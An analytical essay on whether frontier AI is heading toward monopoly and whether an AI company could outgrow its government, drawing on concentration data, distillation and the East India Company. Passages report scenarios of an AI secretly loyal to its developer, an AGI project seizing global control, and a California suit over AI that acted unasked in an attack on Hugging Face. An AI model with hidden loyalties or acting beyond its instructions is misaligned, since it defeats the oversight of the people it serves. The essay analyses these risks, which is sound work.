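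Abecassis and colleagues think these countries must otherwise either rely on American or Chinese models or risk their economies and armies falling behind. If they rely on those models, the supplier's country can cut off access, copy their data or hold back its best systems. Abecassis and colleagues don't count on open-weight models to solve this, because some licences restrict military or commercial use, and governments may stop companies from publishing the weights of more dangerous models.

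A group of countries can split a training bill that would be too large for one. In a memo, Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Twenty countries could split the cost of both for about $1.4 billion each. But a frontier company needs several training runs and many experiments a year. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that their projections are unreliable. For 2026 they project about $1.1 billion for a leading run, whereas Amodei had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion.

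The partnership would start far behind. According to the memo, the other G7 countries together had about 7 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in October 2025. The European Union plans five large centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, and EU commitments total over €20 billion, according to the memo. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than thirty times the EU total. This comparison overstates the gap, because much of Anthropic's computing power will serve customers, but it suggests that the EU's present commitments would not keep a partnership at the frontier for long.

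Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and a public project could concentrate on reliability or on new methods that need less computing power. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already left for American companies, so it is an upper limit on how many the partnership could attract home.

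Owning a second supplier would protect countries better than owning shares in the first. The owners would hold the model's weights, so a foreign company could not cut them off, and a monopolist could not charge them much more than it costs to run their own model. Countries outside the partnership would benefit only if it chose to sell to them. The memo argues that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. This is plausible, but it would not give outsiders a right to buy.

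The plan's biggest weakness is its dependence on chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it sold by American companies. The United States could therefore stop the partnership from training its next model, but it could not switch off a model already running on the members' own machines.

According to the memo, the partnership would produce better datasets, trained staff and shared infrastructure even if it never caught up. Forethought also lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that allies could use to persuade the United States to share control of a joint project. France, Germany, Spain and Britain created Airbus partly because they didn't want an American monopoly on jet airliners, and it now has most of that market. But Airbus took decades to get there, and allies would need a credible rival before the United States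 secured a lasting lead.

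## Is frontier AI heading towards a single supplier?

Treaties and joint projects take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start before knowing whether a monopoly was coming. Market data for 2026 do not suggest that one is. Several companies keep overtaking one another, prices are falling, and open-weight models follow a few months behind. But the data cover only the models that companies sell, and a company could pull ahead first with models it keeps for itself.

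### Measuring concentration

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the concentration index for each stage of the AI supply chain, using data up to July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

| What the index counts | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on one platform, by company, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
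| Frontier models released, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Cloud computing revenue, by company, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier models released, by developer's country, 2023 | about 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier models released, by developer's country, 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 |

All three company scores are below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The lowest score is the least informative because it is based on a count of releases, so a model that hardly anyone uses matters as much as the most popular one. The sample has 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, so it covers far more than the three or four companies that compete to build the best models.

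The usage score comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. The largest supplier there had 19 percent of use in July, and no other reached 16 percent. Akimitsu acknowledges that OpenRouter is only a stand-in for the market. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and people who go straight to ChatGPT or Claude don't appear in its figures. If OpenRouter handled a tenth of all use and one company had half of the rest, that company alone would add more than 2,000 points to the index for the whole market.

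The cloud score has a different weakness. It is based on revenue from all cloud services, 63 percent of which went to the three largest companies, so it does not show who controls the computing power suitable for AI.

Grouping companies by country raises the score because it adds up their shares before squaring them. If ten companies each have a tenth of a market, the index is 1,000. If five of them are Chinese and five American, the index for countries is 5,000. The OpenRouter data show the same effect. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of use in July and American developers about 33 percent, so the index by country is

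66² + 33² = 5,445,

compared with 1,149 for the same use divided by company.

The 2026 index for countries covers only 23 models released by July, so the full year 2025 is a safer guide. Chinese organizations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of at least 4,039, still well above the 2023 figure. Buyers can therefore choose among many companies, but most models come from China or the United States.

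### Chips

Further up the supply chain, ASML is already the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market has a concentration index of 10,000. TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory (an index of 8,100), and three companies make all the high-speed memory (4,174). One company supplies about 86 percent of AI processors, according to Akimitsu.

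How a supplier at this level could hurt its customers depends on how much of their costs it accounts for. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost raises that cost by about 0.1 percent. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is such an input. Its price hardly matters to a chipmaker, but one that needs gallium and can't get it has to stop production. China produces about 99 percent of the basic grade, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. AI processors are a large part of the cost of a data centre, so their supplier can do harm through high prices as well as by refusing to sell.

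Concentration in chips doesn't by itself produce a monopoly in models. Nvidia earns more if many developers bid for its processors. But if a supplier favoured its own developer, as Narechania and Sitaraman fear, competition among developers would last only as long as the supplier found it profitable.

### Turnover and prices

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, identifies language models that no other model outperforms at the same price. The number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in three years, and a place in this group lasts only a few months. A cheap model of modest ability can qualify, so the count does not show how many companies are competing to build the most capable AI. Still, with this much turnover, one company seems unlikely to take over the market soon.

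The number of language model developers has also grown rapidly. The OECD counted 9 in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent, or roughly by half each year.

Customers' bills may rise even as token prices fall, because AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price of a token falls by 80 percent and a task takes 20 times as many tokens, the customer pays four times as much. Falling prices also don't prove that companies lack market power. A developer that cuts its price from $10 to $2 while its costs fall from $5 to 50 cents has gone from charging twice its costs to charging four times its costs. An authority would need to know the company's costs as well as its prices to detect this.

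### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight model lagged behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same test score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December.

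The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days. For more than two years, followers have stayed behind the frontier without falling far behind it.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Raschka's figures give little reason to expect that, since the lag at release has fluctuated between about two and six months.

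The size of the lag also depends on the test. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi also cost half as much as Opus.

Customers care more about what a follower's model can do than how many days it lags behind the leader. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. The two models' lags behind the closed models differed by only five weeks. By 2026, closed models had become useful enough that an open model matching a slightly older one was useful too.

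A competitor with a good model still needs enough hardware to serve customers. If it can serve only a tenth of the market, it can't hold down the leader's prices for everyone else. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot partly solved this problem by publishing the weights, which let other companies serve the model on their own machines.

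### What a monopoly would cost an importing country

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small country that buys all its AI from a foreign supplier. Firms in one part of its economy can adopt AI, and those that do stop employing unskilled workers. These workers crowd into the rest of the economy, where their wages fall.

The supplier charges each adopting firm a fixed access fee and a usage fee that rises with output. The usage fee raises the price of the firm's products. The access fee reduces the number of firms the market can support, so customers have less choice. Both fees go abroad as income for the supplier.

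Athey and Scott Morton express the country's welfare with AI, relative to its welfare without AI, as

W = (m₀ / m₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ−1)).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the adopting firms' unit costs before and after AI, and Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after. F is a firm's domestic fixed cost and φ is the access fee. Households spend a share α of their income on these firms' products, and σ measures how readily they switch from one product to another.

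Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 5. AI cuts unit costs by 20 percent, the access fee is half of F, and national income falls by 10 percent as wages drop and fees go abroad. Then

W = 1.118 × 0.951 × 0.888 = 0.94.

The country is 6 percent worse off than without AI, even though its firms produce more cheaply. It would be 12 percent better off with no access fee and no loss of income. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because in the full model the fees help determine income. Firms adopt AI anyway because each considers only its own costs, not the effect on wages and national income.

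Workers who have lost their jobs to a machine usually benefit if the machine becomes more expensive, because firms hire some of them back. In this model, firms adopt the machine either fully or not at all, so a moderate price increase brings back no jobs. Athey and Scott Morton call the result "double harm", because displaced workers can lose their jobs and also pay more for goods.

The monopolist can't raise its fees without limit, because at some point the firms that use its AI would do better to hire people instead. Hiring people becomes more attractive as wages fall. Up to that limit, the monopolist can shift its charges between the access fee and the usage fee. If a regulator capped only the usage fee, the access fee would probably go up, so any price rule in a treaty would have to cover both.

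The model deliberately assumes a harsh case, in which the country has no exports to expand and no share in the AI company's profits. The results also depend on how well the rest of the economy absorbs displaced workers. The model shows what an importing country has at stake if a monopoly emerges, but it isn't evidence that one will. Athey and Scott Morton think open models and fast followers might keep a leader's prices down. They also point out that some global suppliers may not adapt their products for small countries or sell them there, which would reduce competition in those countries.

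### When a three-month lead compounds

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) discusses the risk that the market will tip towards a dominant company. The most powerful cause of tipping may be AI that speeds up its owner's research. A company with better AI would develop its next model faster, and that model would speed up work on the one after it.

If two companies are on the same path, one three months behind the other, and capability doubles every 12 months, the leader's model is always 2^(3/12) = 1.19 times as capable as the follower's, so customers who can't use the leader's model lose little.

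Now suppose that AI does more of the research with each generation, so that each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. Both companies start from a capability of 1, but the follower starts three months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.19 times |
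| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.41 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.83 times |

The follower stays exactly three months behind, but its model falls from 84 to 35 percent of the leader's capability. So the steady lag in Raschka's data is less reassuring than it seems. A lead of a few months is harmless if capability takes much longer than that to double, but dangerous if capability doubles several times in those months.

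Real followers also copy. Let G be the gap, measured in doublings of capability. If the leader's advantage in research widens the gap at a rate r and copying closes it at a rate c, then after t years

G(t) = G(0) × e^((r − c)t).

A three-month lead at the slower pace is a quarter of a doubling. The lead compounds if the rate r is larger than the rate c, and shrinks if it is smaller. With r at 0.7 and c at 1, the leader is only 10 percent ahead after two years. If something cuts c to 0.2, the leader is 60 percent ahead after the same period.

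Doubling times can't keep shrinking forever, because experiments need computing power and better research software does not immediately produce more chips. If chips become the limit, research may speed up for a while and then settle at a new pace, leaving the leader with a larger but stable advantage. That advantage could still last long enough for the leader to sign up most large customers or buy the next generation of hardware before anyone else.

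### Capital and unreleased models

Rising costs could reduce the number of competitors even without any change in research. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and a forecast cited by the OECD put the total for 2026 at $660 billion. The effect on competition depends on whether the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market. By the earlier calculation from Goldstein and Salib's figures, the market could support up to eight companies. If that cost tripled every year while the profit available to cover it doubled, the market could support five companies after one year, three after two, and only one after five. If both grew at the same rate, it could still support eight.

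A financial crash could have the same effect sooner. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the AI boom to the railway boom and warns that dominant companies could absorb weaker rivals after a collapse. Developers that depend on outside investors would be the most vulnerable, and companies with large profits from other businesses could buy them cheaply. Ordinary merger law could stop some of these purchases, but an authority may hesitate to block one if the weaker company would otherwise go bankrupt.

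A leading company could also stop selling its best model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model 93 days behind the public version is about six months behind the private one. The concentration index doesn't measure this lead because an unreleased model has no market share.

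A company that keeps its model private gives up sales and, while rivals are close, may lose customers to them. Keeping the model private becomes more attractive as the company's lead grows, especially if it would earn more by using the model to speed up research than by selling subscriptions. It could also sell access only to chosen partners. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large companies in areas such as cybersecurity and finance.

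### The dispute over distillation

Followers may be relying on the leaders for some of their progress. In distillation, a developer trains its own "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model. The teacher has to solve each difficult problem only once, and the student's developer can reuse the answer. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

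That example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The documents show that distillation has become a normal industrial practice in China. It is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that many developers distil, but not how good their models would have been otherwise, so we can't tell from them which account is right. Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading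 model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. It probably shortens the lag but doesn't fully explain the capabilities of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If the US government is right, the leaders can widen their lead by blocking suspicious accounts, limiting what their models reveal or keeping their best models private. Each of these lowers c in the equation above, as do American chip controls, which the government said in November it would tighten further. According to Mozilla, American politicians debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

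Leading companies reasonably object to distillation, in which competitors train on their models' outputs, because it gives them less reason to pay for research. But distillation also gives buyers in third countries lower prices and a second supplier. A government that stopped distillation would make a monopoly harder to prevent, unless it found another way for followers to learn.

### Four markets and how to tell them apart

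*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four possible futures based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The last column of the table gives evidence that would point to each future.

| Scenario | Models | Capital needed | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Small newcomers match the best models, and prices fall close to running costs |
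| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Customers switch freely, but few companies enter, and market shares follow computing power |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different | Low | Different companies lead in fields such as medicine and engineering, helped by their own data |
| Big AI | Different | High | The same few companies lead every generation, and their customers accept high prices |

Of the four scenarios, Brent Crude AI best fits the 2026 data. Models from four developers scored within five points of one another in October, while investment in data centres rose steeply. Moonshot was one of the four, which is some evidence for Generic AI, but weaker evidence if Moonshot depended on distilling the others' models. Gahntz expects chip and computing suppliers to do well in all four scenarios, so none of them would remove the concentration among those suppliers.

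Big AI is the closest to monopoly, but it still has several suppliers. To become the only one, a company would have to outlast or buy its rivals, or improve so fast that their models were no longer adequate substitutes. Bankruptcies and merger filings would reveal the first route, but the second might become apparent only when customers tried to switch suppliers and couldn't find an adequate alternative.

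No single number would measure both. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) therefore proposes a dashboard that combines market power with entry, innovation, changes in companies' positions, switching and access to important inputs. For frontier AI, an authority could check whether one developer keeps the lead after each of its rivals has released a new model, and whether customers stay when it raises prices. The authority could also test whether the followers fall further behind after the leaders restrict distillation, which would help settle the dispute between Washington and the Chinese developers.

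The earliest sign that one company's lead is compounding would be a widening gap between the best model it uses internally and the best model its rivals have. Market data don't include this gap, so an authority that wanted to measure it would have to require developers to report the capabilities of their unreleased models.

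## Could an AI company outgrow the government that regulates it?

An antitrust suit, a price cap or a treaty duty would restrain a developer that had pulled far ahead only if its home government could still make it obey. Standard Oil and AT&T were huge, but both obeyed their government. Some people, including Amodei, fear that an AI company might become too powerful for its own government to control, and they cite the East India Company, an English trading firm that came to rule most of India.

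### How a trading company came to govern

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600. Its 218 founders received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with the East and the right to wage war, according to Open's *The First Predator*. The monarch could cancel these privileges with two years' notice, according to Bogart's *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (2017). The Crown was the stronger party for more than a century. James I and Charles I licensed rival traders despite the monopoly. In 1641 Charles forced the Company to lend him pepper worth £63,283, and the Company never recovered about half of the money.

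The East India Company gained power in India as the Mughal Empire broke up. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whose forces it had also beaten, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Within a few years, 250 clerks and 20,000 locally recruited soldiers effectively governed Bengal, which had about 30 million people.

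*The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) reports that during the Bengal famine of 1770, East India Company officials bought up rice and sold it at famine prices, while the Company kept collecting taxes and even raised the rate. In March 1771 its shareholders voted to raise their dividend to 12.5 percent. Warren Hastings, who soon became governor, estimated that 10 million people had died, while the modern historian Rajat Datta puts the figure at 1.2 million.

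The Company could not afford it. In 1770–71 its military and commercial spending in Bengal was 50 percent higher than its revenues there. By the autumn of 1772 it had more than £1.5 million in outstanding bills and owed nearly £1 million in tax. It asked the government for a rescue, and Parliament imposed conditions. Robins and UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* describe the steps by which Parliament then took control:

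| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million and appointed three of the five members of a new governing council in Bengal | Its monopoly, and the power to keep a governor-general whom ministers wanted to remove |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control to direct its civil and military affairs, and let the Crown recall its officials | Its monopoly and most appointments in India |
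| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British firms and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | The administration of India and the monopoly on trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining monopoly and its commercial business | The administration of India, under the Board |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | Its legal existence, until 1874 |

### Why Parliament took so long

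Parliament took 93 years, from 1765 to 1858, to end the Company's rule, partly because the British state and many of its politicians profited from it. From 1767 the government received £400,000 a year from the Company. Nearly a quarter of the members of Parliament held Company shares when they voted that the right to tax Bengal belonged to the Company and not the Crown, according to Open. Those shares would have lost much of their value if the vote had gone to the Crown.

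The Company also had supporters in Parliament who could threaten a government's majority. Bogart counts 57 members of the House of Commons representing its interests in 1784 (10 percent) and 101 in 1805 (15 percent). Governments also needed the Company's army to defend India against France.

Company rules caused further delay. In 1776 the directors voted to recall Hastings, by then governor-general, but the shareholders overruled them. Parliament voted to recall him in 1782, but the shareholders rejected that too, by 428 votes to 75. The 1773 law had given Parliament seats on his council but no power to dismiss him.

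Even politicians who wanted to control the Company distrusted one another. A post in India could make a man rich, so whoever made the appointments could gain a lot of political support. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to replace the directors with seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Commons passed his bill, but the Company warned that it would give Fox control of the appointments, and King George III pressed the House of Lords to defeat it. William Pitt's law of 1784 succeeded by leaving most appointments with the directors.

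Pitt's law gave the government enough power to restrain the Company, but ministers often chose not to use it. The law declared that conquest in India was "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", yet Governor-General Richard Wellesley nearly doubled the Company's territory between 1798 and 1805. The Company's army grew from 18,000 in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805, by Robins's figures. Open gives a higher figure of about 260,000 by 1803, twice the size of the British army. Philip Francis, a former member of the Bengal council, accused the minister in charge of using the Company as "a mask" for the government's own power.

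The Company's history therefore supports two fears. Before 1784 the Company resisted its government, and afterwards the government found it useful. Singh and Reuel (2025) make a similar point about AI developers in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*. They argue that states and companies do not only compete for power, and describe how each can strengthen or weaken the other.

Parliament made the most progress in regulating the East India Company when the Company needed something from it. In 1773 the Company needed a loan. In 1784 it owed the government so much that bailiffs entered its headquarters. In April 1812 it asked for another £2.5 million, just before its charter came up for renewal. By then, manufacturers in Manchester and Liverpool who wanted to sell to India had also organized against it.

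Luck also weakened the Company's defence of its monopoly. An assassin killed Prime Minister Spencer Perceval in May 1812, an election followed, and the share of the Company's members of Parliament who supported the government fell from 57 to 28 percent. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many of the tiny constituencies where the Company's friends had bought seats, and halved the Company's representation in Parliament.

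The Company's Indian subjects had no vote at any stage. In 1782 peasants from Dinajpur, in northern Bengal, carried a petition to Calcutta against taxes they couldn't pay. The Company called it "frivolous", and its troops crushed the revolt that followed. The 1813 reform served British manufacturers, and Parliament raised the duty on Indian cloth at the same time. Dhaka's textile exports to Britain stopped within four years, and by 1840 the city's population had fallen from 150,000 to 20,000. In 1858 the British government replaced the Company as India's ruler, again without giving Indians a say.

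Foreigners who depend on an AI company should therefore not assume that they will be safe once its home government has it under control.

### What obedient AI would change

The East India Company always depended on people who could refuse its orders. In 1857 its Indian soldiers objected to biting open rifle cartridges rumoured to be greased with animal fat forbidden by their religions. Their uprising led Britain to end the Company's rule. Insiders could also expose the Company, as William Bolts did after it expelled him from Bengal. He published an attack on its management in January 1772, a few months before its finances collapsed.

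A company with controllable AI might not need many such people. Suppose a company plans something seriously illegal that requires 200 employees, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing and telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.018,

or less than 2 percent. If AI does all the work except for five people's, the chance is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. Nobody has to become more wicked for the plan to become much easier to hide.

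Employees don't decide independently of one another. One person's refusal can encourage others to refuse, and people may all obey when obedience pays well. Most of the East India Company's staff in Bengal did not refuse to collect taxes during the famine. Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, particularly when employees don't know or care about the victims, but losing it would remove one of the few checks that work without a regulator noticing a problem.

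AI could also remove this check on governments. A state that wanted to read everyone's messages once needed thousands of clerks, some of whom might have refused. If a model can do the reading, any refusal has to come from someone else, perhaps the company that supplies the model.

The argument also concerns dependence. The British government could run its ministries and courts without the Company. A government that used one developer's models to write its software, examine tax returns and defend its networks would need that developer every day. If it threatened the developer with a fine, the developer could threaten to stop the service, or simply let the quality fall. Even without a threat, officials might decide against the fine because they would already know what they could lose.

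### From a technical lead to power over a government

In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how this dependence could arise without anyone planning it. Governments will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and fix security flaws quickly enough. Auditors may need it to detect fraud by other AI systems, and armies may need it to face other countries' AI-run armies.

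The danger is smaller if several companies sell equally good models. But if AI speeds up research so much that a lead of a few months keeps growing, other companies' models might be useless against the leader's. In Cotra's example, people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect them from Claude itself.

She sees two ways the company could then threaten the state. It could sell the government an AI that was secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive. Every ministry would seem to work normally until the government's orders conflicted with theirs. Or the company could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

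Cotra doesn't think governments can easily prevent this by keeping several companies evenly matched. A closer race leaves each company less time for safety work, and nobody knows how to keep them matched. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would have to check that companies meet both requirements.

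The first rule would prevent a company from secretly keeping better models than its customers have, but a company with most of the chips could still run far more copies than they could. The second would partly make up for the loss of people who could refuse illegal orders, since the AI itself would refuse them. It would protect foreigners less, because they may have no rights under the law that the model obeys.

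MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider an even more extreme outcome, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The project would decide what its AI was trained to obey, so its governing board would probably have final control. If the AI then improved itself far beyond human ability, the project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army or disarm other countries without bloodshed. Nobody could force the project to give this power back, though it could choose to.

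They think the likelihood depends on three things:

- how fast AI improves once it does the research;
- how long that fast progress continues;
- how far the project can go without outside suppliers.

If progress slows after a year, rivals may catch up. If the project still needs chips from Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and electricity from a local utility, any of those suppliers could stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar don't know whether either condition will hold, but say the evidence doesn't rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. They present the note as unfinished work on a subject they don't plan to pursue.

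They also think a private company is less likely than a government project to reach this position, because the company's home government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can seize it if it becomes too powerful. Cotra, however, imagines a company pulling ahead before the government can respond. The disagreement depends on whether officials notice in time and can act without the company's help. Soldiers can quickly occupy a data centre, but the government would still need people who could operate the model, and a model that accepted its commands.

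A seizure wouldn't end the danger, either. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that a government would take over in haste and leave other countries out. They prefer control by several democracies, and illustrate why with a simple calculation. If each leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that four independent leaders all want to is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percent. That probably overstates the protection, because political movements spread across borders and a powerful leader can put pressure on the others.

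### Size and access to leaders

Anthropic had a market value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, whereas gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces in one year, so this figure doesn't make Anthropic "bigger" than a country with a GDP of $1.6 trillion.

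A fair comparison would value the country in the same way. If a government collects 30 percent of a GDP of $1.75 trillion, it receives $525 billion a year. If that income continued forever, investors who wanted a 5 percent return would pay $10.5 trillion for it, six times Anthropic's value. This valuation counts only taxes, which are part of what the country produces.

Revenue is easier to compare with GDP because both are yearly figures, but it still overstates a company's size. If a developer earns $50 billion from customers and pays other firms $35 billion for computing power and electricity, it adds only $15 billion to GDP. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated in October that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. That is less than 0.1 percent of world output and about 2 percent of what the US federal government collects in a year. If their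 combined revenue doubled every year, it would match the federal government's income in between five and six years.

None of these figures measures political power well. The East India Company was close to bankruptcy in 1784, when it ruled tens of millions of people. A better comparison looks at subjects, taxes and armies, none of which any AI company has. Thomas Babington Macaulay, an official of the Board of Control, made this comparison in the 1833 debate on the Company's charter, when he said that the Company governed more people than the British state did, with a larger revenue and a larger army.

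AI companies have unusual access to governments. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Hassabis presented his plan for a standards body to the leaders, and in November companies signed the Paris Call alongside states. Attending such meetings lets executives shape proposals before the public hears of them, but it doesn't give them a vote. The East India Company, by contrast, had friends in Parliament who voted on its charter.

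Lobbying is harder to assess, because a minister who already agreed with a company can pass the same law that a successful lobbyist would have secured. In the clearest test in 2026, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, even though some senators wanted one. The administration's opposition to international rules suits the companies better, but Washington has its own reasons to reject those rules.

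### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts is better evidence of who can command whom. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for autonomous killing in war or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Pentagon), ordered his officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes this timeline from the court's opinion.

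On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth used a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing to determine that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Anthropic sued the Department of War. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), lists 15 outside briefs supporting the company, including ones from retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One brief supported the government. On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic, finding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk.

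The majority accepted the government's argument that the risk came from Anthropic's ability to influence its own models, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This is a milder form of the fear of dependence that Cotra describes. A military that uses someone else's model has to trust the supplier not to change the model's behavior at a bad moment.

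The same firm reports that a federal court in California had reached a very different result in August on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

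The full D.C. Circuit may well agree to hear Anthropic's case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. But even if Anthropic won, it would be relying on the state's own courts to protect it.

So in 2026 the US government could still punish a leading AI developer, at least by refusing to buy from it. But it could not make Anthropic accept the contract, and it gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. It could drop Claude partly because other developers sold models of similar quality. If Anthropic had been the only supplier of such models, Hegseth would have had to accept its terms, go without the best AI or try to seize the company.

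The dispute also complicates the idea that companies should always obey the government. Reluctant soldiers and clerks used to limit what a government could do, and Anthropic's terms partly replaced that limit by making it harder to use AI for domestic surveillance. A government whose suppliers could never refuse would have the obedient workforce that people fear a private company could have, but letting suppliers refuse anything would make elected governments depend on the conscience of executives. A law forbidding particular uses would be better than either arrangement, because it would bind the government and every supplier.

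### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators have also used their power to demand answers from AI companies. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal agency that enforces antitrust law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the inquiry concerned possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic has said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models.

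On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit tests whether a state government can hold a leading developer responsible in court, though it concerns AI that did something nobody had asked for rather than a company misusing obedient AI.

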